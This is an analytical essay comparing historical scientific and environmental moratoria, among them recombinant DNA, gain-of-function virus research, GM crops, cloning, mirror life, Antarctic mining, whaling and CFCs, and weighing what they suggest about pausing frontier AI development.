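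In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues around the world to put off two types of experiment. The first might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), called for the halt to last until researchers understood the dangers better or could stop the molecules from spreading. The pause had a planned way to end, because the scientists also proposed an international meeting early the next year and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider drawing up guidelines.

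The signatories admitted they had little experimental evidence of danger. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as "universally observed". Nobody inspected the laboratories, so the phrase can only mean that no violation came to light.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and ended most of the recombinant DNA pause after seven months. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most experiments should go ahead with precautions that matched the risk. The lightest precautions included lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory, and the heaviest included air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. For riskier work, the participants also wanted researchers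 to use bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

| Experiment | Letter of 1974 | Asilomar, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Giving bacteria resistance to useful antibiotics | Deferred | Strong containment if the bacteria infect people |
| Giving bacteria genes for toxins | Deferred | Still deferred |
| Putting animal-virus DNA into bacteria | Deferred | Strong containment, usually with weakened bacteria |
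| Putting DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Researchers should weigh it carefully | Strong containment with weakened bacteria |
| Copying DNA from highly dangerous germs | No separate rule | Deferred |
| Growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products | No rule | Deferred |

Asilomar let some of the halted experiments resume but added others to the list. Some of the work it allowed still had to wait, because NIH did not certify the first suitably weakened bacterium until late 1976.

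NIH had issued its guidelines that June. They kept a ban on the most dangerous experiments and forbade releasing recombinant organisms into the environment. Researchers who broke the rules could lose their NIH funding, but private companies did not have to follow them. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further and halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months before allowing them under a local law.

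NIH began to loosen the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. New evidence had made the danger look smaller. In one test, NIH researchers exposed mice to bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The Asilomar participants had recommended starting with strict standards and changing them as knowledge improved.

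The guidelines are still in force, though NIH now wants to replace them. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover natural germs that cause human disease as well as engineered ones, but would reduce paperwork for low-risk research. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), institutions would need the agency's approval for a written promise to comply and would have to renew it every four years.

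### The argument over Asilomar

Admirers of Asilomar point out that scientists noticed a possible danger before it hurt anyone, stopped work, and resumed under rules that NIH used as a model. No recombinant organism is known to have caused an epidemic since. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, calls the meeting a watershed but says its broader implications "remain controversial".

Some critics think the precautions were a waste of time. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but came to regret it because he thought the dangers were imaginary. If he was right, the good safety record is not evidence that the rules worked, since there would have been no disaster without them. Defenders can reply that nobody knew this in 1974 and that seven months was a short delay in exchange for time to think. That argument is weaker for the guidelines, which restricted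 some harmless work for years.

Other critics object to who made the decision. Biologists largely set the limits on their own research, and the organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Asilomar might have been a good way to prevent laboratory accidents but a poor way for society to decide how to use a new technology. It is good evidence that scientists can keep a short pause and end it in an orderly way, but much weaker evidence that the pause prevented any harm.

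### Risky virus research

In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and the United States altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Scientists call this gain-of-function research because it gives a germ a new or stronger ability. Supporters hoped the work would show which natural mutations to watch for, while critics feared that it could lead to an accident or that terrorists could copy the method.

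In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in certain H5N1 experiments. The pause lasted a year because governments needed more time to write rules. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that new US policies followed a month after it ended. Officials would fund such an experiment only if it met conditions on its scientific value and safety, including that no safer method could answer the same question.

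The government began the next pause in October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu earlier that year and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The halt affected 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them resume.

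The funding pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months, when the US health department introduced a review for research expected to create more dangerous forms of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A panel weighed the risks and benefits of each proposal before the department funded it. The review covered more kinds of pathogen than the pause had, but it allowed funding for projects that passed. Very few proposals reached the panel, partly because funding officials decided which ones to refer.

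COVID-19 increased the pressure for stricter rules because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that a new policy would send more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have. In this case there was no pause, and officials weakened the review system before it took effect.

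On 5 May 2025, a day before that policy was due to take effect, Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for research that might be "dangerous" gain-of-function work. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) said officials would write a replacement policy within 120 days. They missed the deadline, and a former NIH contractor who had reviewed drafts told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the administration released the policy on 28 July 2026, nearly 11 months late.

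The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the case-by-case review with a ban on federal funding. The ban covers research that could seriously harm society and is likely to have any of seven results, such as making a germ spread more easily, helping it to infect new species or bringing back an extinct one. The rules work as follows:

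1. A researcher who applies for federal money states in writing whether the project is dangerous or might be.
2. If it might be, the researcher and a committee at the institution assess the risks and plan how to avoid a forbidden result.
3. An independent body advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. It can recommend a project only if the work stays outside the definition of dangerous research.
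4. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and the right to apply for more for up to five years.

The policy does not ban privately funded research or the purely computational design of new germs, but it calls for officials to monitor the use of AI in biology.

The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued their guidance and the independent body exists. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, CIDRAP expected the new rules to start in mid-November. In September, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and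 is treatable.

Even supporters of tighter control have criticised the wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, said ways of applying the policy could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned in a statement that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

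These objections are reasonable because the ban's scope depends largely on how reviewers interpret whether a result "could" seriously harm society. Under a narrow reading, the ban will work much like the old review, but a broad reading could stop ordinary research on infectious disease. American policy on these experiments has become stricter since 2017, at least on paper.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

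The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in October 1998, though it never formally adopted a moratorium. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling these products and tracing them through the food supply. Farmers could still grow crops that the EU had already approved, unless their own government banned them.

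The EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules in 2003, and they took full effect in April 2004. The next month, the European Commission approved imports of a type of sweet maize, ending a halt of about five and a half years. The moratorium was conditional on these rules, which the countries that announced it had asked for. Several governments kept voting against new crops after the condition was met.

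Under the new system, a company applies for each product, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risk, and the member states vote. If they cannot agree, the Commission can decide. An approval lasts ten years, and food needs a label if more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient is genetically modified.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the general halt had caused "undue delay" in approvals, which broke trade rules. The panel also ruled against several national bans because they were not based on proper risk assessments. It did not decide whether the crops were safe, and it did not object to requiring approval in advance.

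The ruling came two years after approvals resumed, so it did not end the halt, though the complaint may have added pressure to end it. The ruling shows that a country can sometimes defend a licensing system under trade law more easily than an open-ended refusal to decide. A ban on AI imports could face a similar challenge.

The EU has since approved dozens of products for import but hardly any for planting. European farmers grow only one genetically modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved just before the halt. In 2015 the EU let governments ban cultivation without proving a risk, and more than half of them used that power for all or part of their territory. For farmers, the licensing system has been almost as restrictive as the pause, though its written rules look much milder.

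### Heritable gene editing

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. The twins could pass these changes on to their own children.

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on using edited embryos, eggs or sperm to make babies. They suggested that governments ban all such uses for perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, assessed the benefits and risks openly, and found broad support among its own people. Laboratory research could continue as long as it didn't involve starting a pregnancy.

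Jennifer Doudna, who helped invent the editing tool CRISPR, did not sign the proposal for a moratorium. She preferred strict regulation because she thought a moratorium would have no definite end and no path to responsible use. But the proposal included both a time limit and a path, so the two sides were closer than the word "moratorium" made them seem.

No new global moratorium followed. The World Health Organization (WHO) had set up an expert committee after He's announcement, and in 2019 it told regulators not to allow further attempts for the time being. In 2021 the committee published a framework for overseeing all kinds of human gene editing. It recommended a research registry and a way to report illegal or unsafe work, but no country has to follow the framework.

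National laws were often much stricter. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. Many of these laws predated the 2019 appeal. China sent He to prison for three years and then made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

In May 2025, three organisations that represent researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing, twice the length suggested in 2019. They had a commercial reason to distance their own treatments, which do not affect a patient's descendants, from a practice that frightens the public. But their concern was timely, because later that year a start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to research heritable editing. Earlier restraint had been easier because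 hardly anyone was investing in this research.

### The UN cloning treaty

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, so agreement should have been easy.

The governments disagreed about research cloning. Scientists hoped to clone human embryos and use their cells, which would destroy the embryos. Belgium, Britain, China and others wanted a treaty that banned reproductive cloning and let each country decide on research cloning. Costa Rica, the United States and dozens of others wanted to ban both, because they considered research cloning immoral and feared that a narrow treaty would appear to endorse it.

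In November 2003, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 80 to 79 to postpone work on a treaty on human cloning. The negotiators gave up on a treaty a year later, and on 8 March 2005 the Assembly adopted a declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration asked countries to prohibit all human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Countries could interpret that phrase as they liked, and Britain and others said the declaration would not change their policies on research.

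The law of the least ambitious programme predicts that the least willing governments set the terms. In the cloning negotiations, those governments would have accepted a binding ban on reproductive cloning, but governments that wanted a broader ban refused it, and the result was weaker than what the least willing had offered. Campaigners for an AI treaty could make the same mistake by rejecting a narrow ban on the most dangerous work because it seemed to approve everything else. Supporters of a total cloning ban would answer that they sincerely thought a narrow treaty was worse than none.

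Despite the failure, dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning in their own laws, and a Council of Europe protocol bans the practice in the states that have joined. No scientist has credibly reported a cloned baby, although technical difficulty and public disgust may explain this better than the law does.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms. All known life, for example, builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria might fail to stop it. It could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants and permanently damage ecosystems.

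Two chemists warned about mirror life in 1992, but some scientists went on trying to build mirror cells. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (McCarty and Moorhouse) describes a $3 million US grant for this work in 2019. In December 2024, some of the grant's recipients and other researchers published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). It argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed that they were not extraordinarily dangerous.

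The restraint has held so far. Two of the 38 co-authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) also found no group known to be working towards it. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. The July 2026 US policy turned part of this voluntary restraint into a rule, because its funding ban covers the creation of mirror organisms.

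Scientists disagree about how much more to forbid. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce and could be used in longer-lasting medicines, but better methods of making them could also help someone build a mirror cell. WHO reports that some scientists would draw the line at the mirror ribosome, the machinery a cell would need to make mirror proteins. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher, an adviser to the science diplomacy foundation, preferred narrow red lines like this to sweeping global frameworks.

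Asilomar's compromise probably would not work for mirror life. In 1975 scientists relied partly on bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues oppose creating mirror organisms even with such safeguards, and according to the article in Think Global Health, someone with moderate training could remove the safeguards. If containment cannot make the work safe enough, reviewers can set few conditions under which it could resume.

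WHO estimates that mirror cells are at least a decade away, so scientists have given up little by pausing. They may find the pause harder to keep if the cells become feasible and a company sees them as a cheap way to make drugs.

### Why scientists' pauses are easy to start

The 1974 letter could work because the field was small. Its signatories included several people who had invented the methods, and one meeting could bring together most of the leading laboratories. The flu researchers of 2012 and the mirror-life researchers also knew most of the people they needed to persuade. A scientist who ignored a pause would have risked losing the respect of the colleagues who reviewed their papers and grant applications.

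These scientists also depended on a few public funders. NIH helped pay for the Asilomar conference and could enforce its own guidelines without a new law or a police force, by withholding grants from anyone who broke them. Much American biology still depends on NIH money.

The pause also put little money at risk. The Asilomar statement says that recombinant DNA had no practical application "as yet". Genentech, the first company built on it, opened in 1976, after the pause had ended. By 1977, competition was already straining the rules. Researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and started again. Berg wrote in 2008 that another Asilomar would be harder because so many scientists now worked for companies.

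A small group of laboratories led AI in 2023, but they were already competing for customers and investors, and no public funder could stop them by withholding grants. A pause in AI therefore resembles the 1974 letter less than the European halt on crops, which governments had to impose on companies that were ready to sell.

Scientists' pauses were also narrow. The recombinant DNA researchers could do other experiments while they waited, and the flu researchers could study natural viruses. A company would give up much more by halting work on its main product, even if the halt lasted no longer.

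### Whether the later rules were weaker

Most of the later rules were looser in some ways and stricter in others.

| Pause or proposal | What came next | How it was looser | How it was stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | NIH guidelines | Most experiments could proceed | Covered more experiments, with a threat to funding |
| Bird flu research, 2012–13 | US funding conditions | Approved work could resume | Had no end date, and officials could refuse funding |
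| Virus research funding, 2014–17 | Case-by-case review | Approved projects could get money | Covered more kinds of germ |
| European crops, 1998–2004 | Approval system | New products could go on sale | Added labels, tracing and ten-year limits |
| Heritable editing, 2019 | WHO framework | Did not ask countries for a fixed-term ban | Covered all human gene editing |
| Cloning treaty, 2001–05 | UN declaration | Bound nobody | Also covered research cloning |

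The two proposals for global rules lost the most legal force. Neither had started as a working pause, and the UN and WHO had no funding they could withhold from scientists who did not comply. The 1976 guidelines come closest to making a pause more precise without weakening it, because they replaced two broad categories with precautions for each kind of experiment. They were later loosened after new evidence emerged, so pressure alone does not explain the change.

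The European system conceded a lot to importers but little to seed companies that wanted farmers to plant their crops.

More exact rules can replace a pause with little loss of safety if experts can rank the risks and contain the dangerous work. Biologists could do both reasonably well for recombinant DNA. Tests of AI models are less dependable, and developers usually make money by letting millions of people use a model rather than containing it.

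## Bans that held or replaced weaker rules

Strict rules do not always give way to milder ones, and sometimes replace them. In June 1988 the countries that govern Antarctica adopted a licensing system for mining, but three years later they abandoned it and banned mining. Governments have also replaced whaling quotas with a moratorium, and they replaced a plan to halve the use of ozone-destroying chemicals with a plan to end it.

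### How the Antarctic compromise lost

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did not cover mining because hardly anyone expected any. In 1973 a research ship found gas beneath the Ross Sea. In 1977 the treaty's consultative parties, the countries that do enough research in Antarctica to have a vote, agreed that nobody should explore or mine until the parties had settled on rules (Rothwell 1990, *The Antarctic Treaty System*). This conditional moratorium was designed to end in licensing.

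The licensing treaty, the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988), was strict. It allowed no mining until the parties had judged that safe technology existed and that the mining would not significantly harm air, water or wildlife. A commission could open an area only by consensus. A ten-member committee, including any country that claimed the area, would then decide on each project. Operators would have to pay for environmental damage even if they were not at fault.

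The treaty failed in stages:

1. **A veto in the entry rule.** Sixteen of the 20 consultative parties had to join, including enough of the seven countries with territorial claims to set up the committees for every area. In practice, a single claimant could probably block the treaty.
2. **A change in public mood.** In January 1989 an Argentine ship sank off Antarctica and leaked fuel. In March the *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil in Alaska, and in May green candidates won seats in Tasmania's parliament.
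3. **Two refusals.** On 22 May 1989 Bob Hawke, Australia's prime minister, announced that his country would not sign. France joined him that August in proposing full environmental protection instead.
4. **A period with both options open.** In October 1989 the parties scheduled one meeting on environmental protection and another on liability under the mining treaty. In February 1990 New Zealand, whose diplomat had chaired the mining talks, set ratification aside.
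5. **A quicker legal form.** At a meeting in Chile in late 1990, delegates chose to add a protocol to the existing treaty, which they could write faster than a new convention. They agreed to ban mining but not on how long the ban should last.
6. **A concession to the last holdout.** At talks in Madrid in June 1991, the United States wanted different terms for amending the ban, and other countries offered it a way out. If countries agreed to lift the ban but the change did not take effect within three years, any of them could leave. The United States asked for more time to consider the amendment procedure, so the June talks ended without agreement, as a British minister told Parliament in Hansard (1991). President Bush accepted the offer on 3 July because it protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations", according to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library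 (1991).

The parties signed the protocol that October, and it took effect in 1998. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains that the mining ban does not expire in 2048, contrary to common belief. Until 2048, lifting the ban requires unanimous agreement. After that, any consultative party can call a review conference, but a change would still need ratification by every country that was a consultative party in 1991, and rules for controlling mining would have to be in force.

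The law of the least ambitious programme usually favours the government that wants the weakest rule, because everyone remains free to act until there is a deal. But in Antarctica a halt on mining had been in place since 1977, so a country that opposed mining could keep the halt going by refusing the licensing treaty, while countries that wanted mining needed nearly everyone's consent. Supporters of licensing could reply that the halt was too weak to last if minerals became valuable, which gave both sides a reason to reach a deal.

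Dodds (2021), in *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty 30th anniversary*, describes Australia's motives as partly environmental, financial, economic and electoral. Australia's mining industry disliked strict rules anywhere, so it had its own reasons to oppose the licensing treaty. Darby (2023) argues that campaigners and other non-state actors were the driving force behind the treaty's defeat. Jackson (2019), in *Who saved Antarctica?*, concludes more cautiously that nobody could have predicted or orchestrated the circumstances.

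The ban also cost little. Geologists knew of no deposits worth mining, so no company had to close a mine and no government lost any tax. The protocol that imposed the ban was not stricter than the mining treaty in every way. Britain's chief negotiator thought the treaty had tougher environmental conditions. The parties agreed on new liability rules only in 2005, and these have still not taken effect.

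The need for consensus can also block new protection. In May 2026, China and Russia stopped the consultative parties from giving emperor penguins special protection, although an overwhelming majority supported it, according to Jiji Press's *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026).

### Whaling

The International Whaling Commission began with quotas. Until 1972 it counted Antarctic catches in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale equalled two fin whales or six sei whales. For years it set a single quota for all countries combined, so fleets raced to fill it. Soviet fleets also hid about 180,000 kills over several decades. Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*.

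In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to cut commercial whaling quotas to zero from the 1985/86 season. It intended the ban as a pause and promised to assess whale numbers and consider new quotas by 1990. Scientists developed a method for calculating safe catches, but the commission never used it to reopen commercial whaling.

Countries that wanted to continue had several ways to do so:

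- **Objection.** A member that objected within 90 days did not have to obey. In the first season, Japan and the Soviet Union killed 4,969 minke whales under objections, according to WWF's *Total whales killed in whaling operations since the IWC whaling moratorium* (2010). Norway still hunts under its objection.
- **Research permits.** Japan dropped its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, then gave its whalers permits for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify.
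- **Leaving.** Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that let it hunt. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

The moratorium also allows Indigenous communities to hunt for subsistence.

Catches still fell by 82 per cent, from 6,718 whales in 1986 to 1,213 in 2023, by Statista's count. Of the 2023 total, 550 were caught under objections or reservations, or in breach of the rules, and countries outside the commission killed another 294. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reports in *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) that Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024. It also credits the moratorium with saving several species from extinction.

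The moratorium was not the only cause of the decline. Catches had been falling since the 1960s because whales were scarce and cheaper products had replaced whale oil.

In 2010 the commission considered a compromise that would have accepted some commercial whaling for ten years if the whaling countries reduced their catches. The deal might have spared some whales, but opponents did not want to make commercial whaling legitimate again, and the talks failed. Restoring quotas takes a three-quarters majority, so opponents needed just over a quarter of the votes to keep the ban.

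### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the 1970s chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The protocol that governments signed in Montreal in September 1987 required developed countries to cut their CFC use to 20 per cent below 1986 levels by 1994 and to half of 1986 levels by 1998, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

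In 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had more time, and a fund financed by richer countries helped with their costs.

Substitutes made the tighter rules affordable. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that in March 1988 the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer, refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. That month a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere. Three weeks after its refusal, DuPont said it would stop as substitutes became available. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and the company could hope to sell the substitutes. The partial cuts had helped by guaranteeing a market for them.

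The Montreal Protocol discouraged countries from staying out by barring members from trading CFCs with non-members. A non-member without its own factories would eventually have run out of CFCs. A company also gained little by moving its factory to a non-member country, because it could not sell the chemicals back to members. By 2012, 197 countries had ratified the protocol, according to UNEP's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2012).

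The procedure for tightening the rules also helped. According to the EPA, once the parties agree to cut an already controlled chemical faster, the change applies automatically to all of them. None can opt out by objecting, as whaling countries could.

The protocol had an unusually favourable starting point. The US government estimated that, even if no other country joined, cutting CFCs would bring Americans more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. By that estimate, the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

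The phase-out has needed some policing. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted. The EPA expects the ozone layer to recover fully around mid-century.

### Driftnets

In the 1980s, fishing fleets from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan used drifting nets up to 50 kilometres long, which also killed dolphins, turtles and seabirds. In December 1989 the UN General Assembly called for a moratorium on large driftnets on the high seas by mid-1992, but allowed an exception wherever countries agreed on effective conservation measures. Two years later it dropped the exception and called for a worldwide halt by the end of 1992.

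UN resolutions like these are not binding, but the United States threatened to ban fish imports from countries whose ships kept using the nets, and the three main fleets stopped. Fishermen could switch to other equipment. Some illegal driftnet fishing continues, particularly in the Indian Ocean.

### What the lasting bans had in common

The scores below are rough judgements. "Outsiders" means countries, companies or scientists that refuse to take part.

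| Case | Result | Parties that matter | Profit or advantage forgone | Detection | Substitutes | Clarity of the line | Punishment for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic mining | Held | 26 | Almost none | Easy | Mines elsewhere | Clear | Weak |
| Commercial whaling | Mostly held | A few whaling countries | Modest and falling | Fairly easy | Other oils and meat | Blurred by research permits | US pressure |
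| CFCs | Tightened | A few dozen producers | Modest | Fairly easy | Arrived quickly | Clear | Trade limits |
| Driftnets | Mostly held | Three main fleets | Modest | Fairly easy | Other fishing gear | Clear | US import bans |
| International control of the bomb, 1946 | Never began | Two | Very large | Hard | None | Blurred by civil use | Disputed |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Broke down | Three | Large | Hard underground | None | Clear | Rivals could resume |
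| Above-ground nuclear tests, 1963 | Held among its three negotiators | Three, later five | Small | Easy | Underground tests | Clear | None |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Held for most | Dozens | Large for some | Mixed | Allied protection | Blurred by civil use | Sanctions |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Held, then eased | Dozens of laboratories | Small | Hard | Other experiments | Fairly clear | Loss of reputation |
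| European crops, 1998–2004 | Became licensing | 15 governments | Modest | Easy | Ordinary crops | Clear | No access to the market |

The clearest difference between these cases is that where a ban lasted, the people who stopped usually lost little or had an alternative. American and Soviet weapons designers could test underground, and fishermen could use other gear. In the two clearest failures, governments believed they were giving up something vital to their security, with nothing to replace it.

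Having few parties was not enough, since those two failures involved only two or three countries. Easy detection helped, but biologists kept their 1974 pause without inspectors. Punishing outsiders probably mattered most for CFCs and driftnets, because outsiders could otherwise have profited by supplying the market that others had left.

Voting rules also made the bans durable. In Antarctica and at the whaling commission, opponents of a ban needed broad agreement to lift it. But the rules could not stop a country from leaving, and Japan left the whaling commission.

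These comparisons prove little. Six conditions that can each be present or absent combine in 64 ways, and ten cases can cover at most ten of those combinations. Anyone filling in such a table already knows which bans lasted, and may judge a sacrifice small because people accepted it. The cases are also not independent, because the United States used its economic power in several of them.

### The cases nobody remembers

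Antarctica and the ozone layer are often cited because they are famous successes, so they are a poor guide to how often bans succeed. Famous failures can also mislead. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, argues that people remember the weapons governments built and forget those they considered but never built. Examples include a proposed American bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

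Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, but says that many need much more analysis. Their causes are often disputed. For example, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but the poor batteries of the time are at least as good an explanation. Dropping a project because it has no prospect of success is not the kind of restraint that a pause requires.

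The evidence on treaties in general is better. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies and found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, except those on trade and finance. Enforcement was the only design feature they found that might make other treaties work better. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of moratoria, which would have to list all serious proposals, including forgotten ones, and record what happened to each. Without that list, nobody can say how often proposed pauses weaken.

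### How frontier AI scores

Informed people can look at the same facts about AI and score it very differently:

| Condition | Reasons for a favourable score | Reasons for an unfavourable score |
|---|---|---|
| Parties that matter | Two countries and a handful of companies lead | Better algorithms and open models let more developers catch up |
| Profit or advantage forgone | Companies could keep selling today's models | Investors are paying for much stronger ones, and governments fear losing a military lead |
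| Detection | Large data centres are hard to hide | Small sites and research are easy to hide |
| Substitutes | Existing models and specialised systems already do much useful work | Nothing else offers what superintelligence might |
| Clarity of the line | Inspectors can measure a compute limit | The limit is arbitrary, and experts disagree about what counts as superintelligence |
| Punishment for outsiders | A few companies control the supply of advanced chips | China is building its own supply, and few countries could punish the United States |

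People disagree most about how much a pause would cost. A ban on superintelligence alone can be compared to the ban on Antarctic mining, because nobody sells superintelligence yet and companies could keep their current products. But no mining company had spent billions of dollars preparing to dig in Antarctica, whereas AI companies are already spending far more than that on systems a ban might forbid. A halt to all stronger models would be more like asking whalers to stop while whales were plentiful and whale oil sold well.

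Maas is fairly pessimistic about restraining AI. Past restraint was easier when a technology would take a long time to build and earn nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI earns money at every stage, and many organisations develop it. But the public has become warier since 2022, and most Americans now tell pollsters they favour slowing AI down, so public opinion may support restraint more than it did then.

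The Montreal Protocol offers some support for a middle regime, because its partial cuts encouraged companies to develop the substitutes that made a full phase-out possible. Limits on the speed of AI development might similarly reward companies for finding safer ways to build capable systems. But chemists could test whether a new refrigerant cooled a room without destroying ozone, while researchers do not yet have an equally dependable test for whether a very capable AI system will stay under human control.
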